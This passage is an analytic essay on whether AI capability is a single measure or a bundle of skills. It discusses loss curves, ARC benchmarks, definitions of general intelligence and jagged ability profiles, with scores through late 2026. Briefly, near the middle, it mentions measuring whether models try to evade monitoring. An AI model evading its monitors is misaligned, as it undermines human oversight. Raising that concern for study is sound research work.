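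The fall could also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. That would explain why loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models became far more capable. During those years, OpenAI's progress came mainly from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering.

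METR researchers have since suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how good a model's immediate guess at each token is. On a benchmark, a model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, much as a person can use paper to do a multiplication they couldn't do in their head. A company might improve the immediate guess one year and the use of working the next, with benchmark scores rising steadily throughout. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis.

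GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against a single measure than the mismatch in speed is. It is ahead of o3 on one measure and behind on the other, and stretching a scale cannot change the order of the models, so at least two quantities are needed to describe them. The mismatch in speed could be due to the scales alone, because the index has no natural unit and a large fall in loss could be the same improvement as a small rise in the index.

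### Many separate skills behind a smooth curve

Kaplan was also the lead author of a 2020 paper showing that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger networks, more text and more computing power. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and his colleagues, showed how a large number of separate skills could produce the same curve, so its smoothness need not mean that a single quantity is growing.

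In their model, knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose that every token requires exactly one skill. The commonest skill is needed for 1/2 of tokens, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and skill number k for 1/(k(k + 1)). A network has a loss of 0.5 on tokens whose skill it has learned and 2.0 on all the others. Once it has learned the first n skills, it lacks the skill for a share 1/(n + 1) of tokens, so

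loss = 0.5 + 1.5/(n + 1).

| Skills learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.65 |
| 99 | 0.515 |
| 999 | 0.5015 |

The model learns each skill suddenly, and no skill helps with any other. Yet the loss curve soon looks smooth, because each new skill is rarer than the last and lowers the average loss by less. If the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the avoidable loss after learning n skills is proportional to 1/n^α. Researchers find this kind of curve, called a power law, in real models.

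Now suppose that the odd-numbered skills are for programming and the even-numbered ones are for medicine. A network with 100 skills has 50 of each, and a network with 1,000 has 500 of each. Across such networks, programming and medical scores rise together, and loss predicts both perfectly. But a developer who teaches the 100-skill network ten more programming skills will lower its loss without improving its medical scores. Loss could therefore be a smooth, predictive single measure even if the bundle view were true.

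The example also suggests why nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. The network needs skill number 1,000 for only about one token in a million, so learning it lowers the loss by 0.0000015. If that skill is the missing step in a proof, a network that can prove the theorem and one that can't could have losses too close to tell apart.

Michaud and his colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of hundreds of small, unrelated puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while their average loss fell smoothly. They then looked at Pythia, a family of real language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly once a model was large enough, as expected if prediction depended on a single skill. On others it fell gradually as model size increased, and they suggested that predicting those tokens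 draws on many skills. They also grouped tokens that seemed to use the same part of the network, and found groups for tasks such as continuing a numbered list.

This is good evidence that separate skills could produce the curve, but much weaker evidence that they do in large models. The groups depended on the method used to find them, and a single growing ability would explain gradual improvement equally well. The model also doesn't specify how broad each skill is. Continuing a numbered list is a narrow skill, but keeping track of which of several things a sentence refers to would help with law, medicine and code. There could be many skills that are each used across many tasks, like the elements in Thomson's account of human g.

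### What the exchange settles

Kaplan's figures are enough to reject pretraining loss as a complete measure of ability. They don't show that AI ability has many parts, because the index he compares with loss is also a single number. Its rise from 127 to 142.5 could come from a moderate improvement at everything or a large one in a few subjects. For o1, the second seems more likely. When OpenAI introduced an early version in 2024, the company's human raters preferred it to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some kinds of writing.

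Kaplan himself recommends using several measures. He would keep loss as an early warning, but also measure capability after all training is finished, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer needs several measures even if intelligence is a single capacity, because a model's capability doesn't determine whether it will try to evade its monitors.

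For an intelligence explosion, what lowers the loss matters more than whether loss is the right measure. In the earlier example, teaching the network more programming did not improve its medical skills. But if an AI system discovered a better training method that let the same network learn 1,000 skills instead of 100 from the same text, both programming and medicine would improve, even though no skill had transferred to another.

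Improvements of this kind seem to be driving progress. Kaplan says that better algorithms now matter so much that a model's loss indicates its ability far better than its total training compute does. His colleague Sam McCandlish adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than people often assume. But a better method can still extract only what the text contains.

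## Learning new tasks: the ARC tests and the dispute over generality

A better training method can improve many skills at once, even if none of them transfers to another. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn skills, and that the skills themselves are only its output. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he contrasts a tradition that treats intelligence as a collection of task-specific skills with one that treats it as a general learning ability, and bases his definition on the second.

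Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Measuring it means accounting for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much it practised) and generalisation difficulty (how far new situations differ from the ones it practised). Suppose two chess programs are equally strong, but one has played 500 games and the other 50 million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with a library of openings.

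The definition combines parts of the unitary and bundle views. If one system needs ten hours of practice per skill and another needs one, 1,000 hours of practice will teach the first 100 skills and the second 1,000. Faster learning helps in every subject, but neither system can acquire a skill that it has no way to practise. The definition also leaves out how well a system performs after it has learned, which matters to forecasters because a system that learned medicine very inefficiently could still be an excellent doctor. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole everyday notion reduces to it.

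### Chollet's case against an explosion

In 2017 Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, so a better brain alone would change little. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

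Chollet suggests that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to control eight arms, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also writes that feral children, who grow up without human culture, don't develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He grants that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised to control an octopus's body, but argues that a person at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as people learn to fly aeroplanes. He adds that humans, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon.

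As for feral children, Yudkowsky points out that the visual system also fails to develop properly without light. Children could be expected to have both light and company, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could do without them. He argues that the failure of one design without culture doesn't show that every design would fail. His example is AlphaGo Zero. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days by playing against itself.

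AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the claim that a mind needs an inherited culture, but weaker evidence against the claim that the environment limits progress, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games in a few days. Nobody has a simulator that accurate for the human body or a national economy.

### What the ARC tests ask for

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

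In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first input grid might contain a hollow blue rectangle and a single red cell some distance away. In the output, red fills the rectangle and the single cell is gone. In the second pair, the rectangle is larger, the single cell is green, and green fills the rectangle in the output. The rule "fill the rectangle with the colour of the single cell, then erase that cell" fits both pairs, whereas "fill the rectangle with red" fits only the first. The test grid has a tall rectangle and a yellow cell, so the solver should fill the rectangle with yellow, although no example contained yellow.

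These puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects, colours, and inside and outside, so a model gains little from having read about law or history. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, after some systems had beaten the original using huge amounts of computing power. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some untrained people can solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

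ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player must experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median. This standard is stricter than typical human performance, because a typical person would need fewer actions than the median on some levels and more on others, and the median excludes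 people who never finished.

### Scores up to late 2026

ARC Prize announced in December 2025 that the winning system in that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, had solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%.

The large commercial models improved quickly too. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores, as percentages:

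| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The cost of solving the original puzzles has fallen steeply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches, puts it at $4,500 per task for OpenAI's o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2, which came out about a year later.

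ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports 70.3% and 100%, respectively, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

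At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

People are still much cheaper than Astra. Participants earned $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts even if all of them succeeded. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower a model's score. Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people therefore depends on whether one counts actions or money.

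### General learning or practice at puzzles

A high score would be less impressive if it came from training on similar puzzles. The winner of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples, according to the survey. ARC Prize also found signs that large models had been trained on ARC material. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions hadn't mentioned colours, yet some models' written reasoning named the correct colour for each number.

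Narrow systems can do fairly well too. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. With changes, the same approach also worked beyond grid puzzles, rediscovering equations in physics and biology from noisy data.

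*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The scores in the table support that warning. GPT-5.6 solved over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored below 8% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small solved over 80% but scored below 3%. If learning were a single capacity and both tests measured it well, a model that did very well on one should not have done so badly on the other.

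But at least part of GPT-5.6's failure came from poor memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the model's low score was puzzling because it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Letting it keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history tripled the score. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, an unmodified GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the public games. The team reported the score itself and could study those games while designing the harness, but the model evidently already had much of the necessary ability. Memory works here like attention in process overlap theory, where one weak shared process limits performance on many tasks.

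People designed the method in that harness. GPT-6 Astra later did something similar with less help. It invented a compact notation for object positions and the effects of its actions, and in a version of the test where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For one maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. This looks much more like learning than recalling answers, but a company could have trained its model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders couldn't tell.

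Even without such training, the action count covers only what happens within a game. Chollet's definition also includes earlier experience, which for a language model means all the text it was trained on. Human players bring decades of experience, much of it with physical objects and some of it with video games. No one has a good way to measure both kinds of experience on the same scale, so ARC-AGI-3 can show that a model learns new games in few moves but not how intelligent it is by Chollet's full definition.

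ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require developing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also made a mathematical argument that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

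Coin flips illustrate the theorem. A learner sees two flips and predicts the third. Three flips can come out in eight ways, and if all eight are equally likely, two heads are followed by heads as often as by tails. The same is true of every other pair of first flips, so any rule for predicting the third will be right half the time.

Now suppose that the coin is biased, but the learner doesn't know by how much, and every bias is equally likely. Two heads in a row are then evidence that the coin favours heads. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next flip is heads, after M heads and N tails:

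(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After two heads, the probability of a third is 3/4. The first two flips match in 2/3 of cases, and a learner who predicts the more common result so far will then be right 3/4 of the time. When they don't match, the learner will be right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. The theorem still holds, but it describes the first situation, in which past flips carry no information about future ones.

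Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule to explain how one learner can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule gets close to the coin's true bias, whatever it is, after a couple of hundred flips. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will notice the repeating pattern, while Laplace's rule will only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, the most general example, is an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. It could learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer can run it.

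Each of these learners would do no better than chance in a world without patterns, but our world has plenty of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and was annoyed that Chollet had used it to draw conclusions about AI. The theorem does establish that every learner needs some assumptions about its world. Whether one set of assumptions works for chemistry, law and negotiation depends on what those subjects are like, which the theorem doesn't cover.

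### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that gives more weight to worlds with simple patterns. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and calculate it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum includes every environment a computer could produce. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768, so an expected reward of 1 in the first adds as much to the sum as an expected reward of 1 in each of 1,024 environments of the second kind.

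Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no method can find the shortest program in every case. The weights also depend on the programming language, since the shortest program for a given world may be longer in one language than in another.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unachievable, arguing that no finite system could perform strongly across every computable environment. That would be a good objection if the definition set a passing score, but Legg and Hutter measure intelligence on a scale. Because the weights shrink so fast as environments become more complex, an agent can score well by succeeding in fairly simple environments, even if it fails in nearly all the complex ones.

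The measure doesn't help decide between the unitary and bundle views. An agent with one powerful way of learning could score highly, and so could an agent with thousands of separate tricks, one for each of the simplest environments. The second agent would gain almost nothing from improving one trick.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun attacked the idea of general intelligence with reasoning similar to that in Chollet's essay. He argued that human intelligence seems general only to humans. The Decoder reports his example that people play chess badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Demis Hassabis accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, but found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering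 had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is over what "general" means. Both accept that human brains are finite, that computers play chess better than people, and that people can learn many things their ancestors never did. Hassabis calls the human mind general because it can do so much, while LeCun points to everything it can't do and calls it specialised. In 2019, Chollet called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms.

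Hassabis also described brains and AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they could carry out any computation with enough time and memory. This is a low bar, because an ordinary laptop meets it too. His stronger claim is that such a system could learn anything computable, which would also require enough data. Good learners differ from poor ones in how much data they need.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, though they object to his using human performance as the benchmark.

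They also make a factual prediction that goes beyond the dispute over words. They expect that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will not match a specialist at either, because unrelated tasks compete for the same network. They cite AlphaFold, which Hassabis's company designed to predict the shapes of proteins. The ARC results are mixed on this point. The specialised systems are far cheaper, but GPT-6.2, which can also write essays and programs, has a higher score on ARC-AGI-2 than the winner of the 2026 competition. The comparison is rough, since the competition limited computing power and used a different set of puzzles.

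Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of its network. So a single model that beat every specialist would not refute them if it had specialised parts. How far an improvement would spread through such a model would depend on how much those parts share.

LeCun's riskier prediction is that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by predicting one token after another, because small errors build up. If each token has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-token answer has almost no chance. But the calculation holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. Models now write proofs and programs far longer than 1,000 tokens, and in the ARC games Astra wrote code to check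 its predictions against what happened.

Despite their quarrel, LeCun and Hassabis both said at Davos in January 2026 that they doubted language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it. They disagree more about what to build next. LeCun and his co-authors doubt that any single architecture will be enough and recommend combining several kinds of model. These include world models, which predict the consequences of actions in a simplified picture of the world rather than predicting text word by word. If they are right, a discovery that improved one kind of model might do little for the others.

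## Uneven ability profiles in AI systems

An AI model that proves a famous theorem may still misread a wall clock. AI researchers say such a system has a jagged profile: it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. This looks like evidence for the bundle view, because if both tasks relied on a single capacity, one might expect a model that could prove the theorem to read the clock too.

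### The consultants' frontier

The image of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks related to launching a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher than those without it. The remaining consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of figures, along with notes from staff interviews that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of those without GPT-4 got the right answer, compared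 with 60% to 70% of those who had it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI can do some tasks but fail at others that seem equally hard to people. They designed the second task in their experiment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that professionals don't always notice them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

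### Scoring ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, so an AI with 100 points would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
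|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven scores rose from GPT-4 to the newer model, and three stayed the same. Some of the rise came from the newer model's ability to process images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not do. Neither model could store long-term memories, so neither could summarise a draft the user had shown it the day before. The project website still lists scores for only these two models.

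A total score can hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises imbalance. An extreme version would multiply the ten scores instead of adding them, which would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

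Even a perfect score of 100 points would not show whether general intelligence is one capacity or a bundle of separate skills. A company could reach that score by improving one capacity that all ten areas need, or by completing ten separate projects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition measures how many areas a system covers, not whether its abilities carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

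Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. In March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the proposal and opened a public contest to build the tests.

### An index of jaggedness

Another group at Google DeepMind wanted to measure the unevenness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest three kinds of profile. One lists cognitive abilities such as memory, another lists practical skills such as coding, and the last is based on what people actually use AI for. On each task, they compare the model with people:

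z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model's z-score on each task is limited to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these scores across all the tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of 0, whether it performs above or below people.

They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the original ARC puzzles:

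| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the task the older model was weaker at. Morris and colleagues present this only as a worked example and leave real measurements to later research.

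The example also shows how much the index depends on the comparison group. AIME contestants are teenagers who qualified through earlier contests, while members of the public took the ARC puzzles. If the mathematics scores were also measured against the public, they would probably reach the limit of 3, and the two indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Ceilings cause another problem. Full marks on both tests would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, so even a model that never made a mistake would have an index of 0.47. With harder tests, the limit of 3 would instead hide unevenness. A model far beyond people at everything would score 3 on every task and look perfectly smooth, even if it were a thousand times better at some tasks than at others.

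### The profile in late 2026

Mathematics is among the clearest strengths of AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture, open since the late 1970s, about the difficulty of computation.

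Freelance work is harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

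The contrast is partly due to how people score the two kinds of work. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) distinguishes work where one success is enough from work where one failure can do great harm. Thousands of agents can fail to prove a theorem as long as one of them succeeds and a program can check the proof. A freelance client wants one finished product, and usually no program can check its quality. A score of 100% is also not a fair human standard, because a second professional of equal skill would succeed only half the time if the judges never called a tie.

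A project fails if any essential part fails. Suppose each project has ten steps and each step succeeds independently. A model with a 69% success rate per step would complete about 2.5% of projects, while one with 85.5% would complete 21% and one with 91.5% would complete 41%. Fable could therefore complete twice as many projects as Opus by being only six points more reliable at each step. But a model that was 99% reliable at nine steps and 45% reliable at the tenth would also complete 41%. We can't tell from the overall score whether a model is slightly unreliable at everything or has one bad weakness.

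Reading clocks was a well-known weakness of AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasted their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with their inability to tell the time reliably. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, describes ClockBench, a test Alek Safar launched in September 2025 that showed 180 clock faces to eleven models and five people. The people were right 89.1% of the time and the best model 13.3%. A year later the best model reached 66.7%, still below the human score.

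Image models also have difficulty drawing clocks. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and the models tend to reproduce that time. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked models to draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Across twenty current models, all three clocks were correct in 34% of images. Describing the positions of the hands in words did not help, but adding a drawing of a reference dial raised the figure to 75%.

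Results on other visual tasks vary. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw the floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each, and Gemini 4 Carbon has matched the human score of 0.586. The same model leads Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests questions about scientific images, with only 64%. Using software tools more often doesn't necessarily help on that test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only one point higher.

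Running a business used to be another standard example of AI failure. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. AI systems have done worse with real customers in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lets them start businesses with real money. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. Many businesses that people start also lose money at first, so these losses alone do not show that AI systems are worse than people at running a business.

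### What the gaps imply

Part of this unevenness comes from measuring AI against people. Suppose a machine scores 100 at everything on some neutral scale, while people score 150 at vision and 5 at arithmetic. The machine will look brilliant at arithmetic and poor at vision, although its own profile is even. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that reasoning was much easier for computers than perception. One explanation is that animals have been evolving vision for hundreds of millions of years, while arithmetic is a recent invention that people learn slowly and do badly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether the unevenness is fundamental or comes from comparing AI with people.

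The yardstick can't explain all of the unevenness, because versions of the same model can also have different strengths. On an earlier leaderboard from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat, which answers without reasoning at length, read 32.8% of clocks correctly, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort read 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% without extended reasoning and 14.4% with it. Extended reasoning greatly improves mathematics scores, but it evidently didn't help these models read clocks.

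But models seem to struggle with clocks because of vision rather than reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when models read a clock correctly, they almost always got follow-up questions right, such as what the time would be in another time zone. Safar suggests that unusual clock faces are rare in training data. Models may therefore have one general ability to reason about time but give wrong answers because they misread the picture.

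Missing memory can have similar effects, and it accounted for part of GPT-5.6's low score on the ARC games. Limited access can also hold a system back. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant experiment, describes a system based on GPT-4.1 that reproduced 12 medical evidence reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 work-years. It was more accurate than human reviewers but couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so people still had to finish the job.

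*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows mathematically how one mechanism can produce a jagged profile. It places tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where the AI has the right answer. Between those points, the correct answer varies unpredictably, and the AI estimates it from the nearest answers it has. The expected squared error in the middle of a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so it is four times as large in a gap of length 8 as in one of length 2.

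If more training makes the known points four times as dense, the average gap and the expected squared error both fall to a quarter of their previous values. This greater coverage improves average performance across the whole range, but the profile stays jagged because the gaps are still random, and the longest are still many times the length of the shortest. A jagged profile can also improve narrowly, as when an engineer fills one gap by hand and improves only the tasks in that gap.

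*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues for a position closer to the bundle view. Training has limited time, data and computing power, and develops some abilities more than others. The paper proves that when training concentrates its changes to the network in a few directions, the gains in ability must also be uneven. For example, Breunig (2025) writes in *2025 in Review* that developers can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming because software can check the answers, and that models have improved most in these areas. This explains where the profile peaks, but it doesn't show how much the practice also improved other abilities.

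How the gaps close could provide more evidence. It would support the bundle view if companies had to fix each weakness with its own data, and the unitary view if weaknesses disappeared while the companies were working on something else. Mollick describes companies looking for what the historian Thomas Hughes called "reverse salients", single problems that hold back a whole system. When Google improved its image generator, its software could also make good presentation slides, because it could draw each slide as a picture. The work targeted one component but improved several kinds of task.

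The clock results are hard to classify. In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected and labelled photographs of real clocks and trained models on them, which made the models much more accurate at telling the time. But outsiders don't know whether the leading companies' models improved between 2025 and 2026 because they were trained on clocks or because their vision improved in general. Most of ClockBench's pictures are private, but a company could easily generate millions of its own for training.

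Floor plans offer slightly better evidence of a broad improvement, because few customers ask for them, so companies have less reason to train on them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model built to help robots understand space, ranks near the bottom of Andon Labs' list, behind about thirty general models. This suggests that general progress in AI can outweigh special training in spatial reasoning, though it doesn't show that such training is useless, since many of the general models are newer and probably larger.

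### Whether unevenness is growing

Nobody has published a good series of measurements of how the gap between AI's best and worst performance changes over time. Coey says the gap is growing, because the best performance keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes, but gives no data. Results from the two Gemini models suggest the opposite, though they cover only two tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored more abilities, ten in all, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation across the ten scores rose from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, so the newer model was slightly more uneven in absolute terms. But the average score more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to 55%. Whether GPT-5 counts as more or less uneven than GPT-4 can therefore depend on whether a model's best and worst abilities are compared by their difference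 or their ratio.

The gap between AI and human performance has narrowed on the best-known weaknesses. On clock reading, it fell from 76 points to 22 in a year. However, developers pay more attention to famous failures, so these probably get fixed faster than obscure ones. Researchers also keep designing new tests around whatever current models do badly and dropping tests that have become too easy. Published tests would then always include some embarrassing failures, even if failures were becoming rarer in everyday use.

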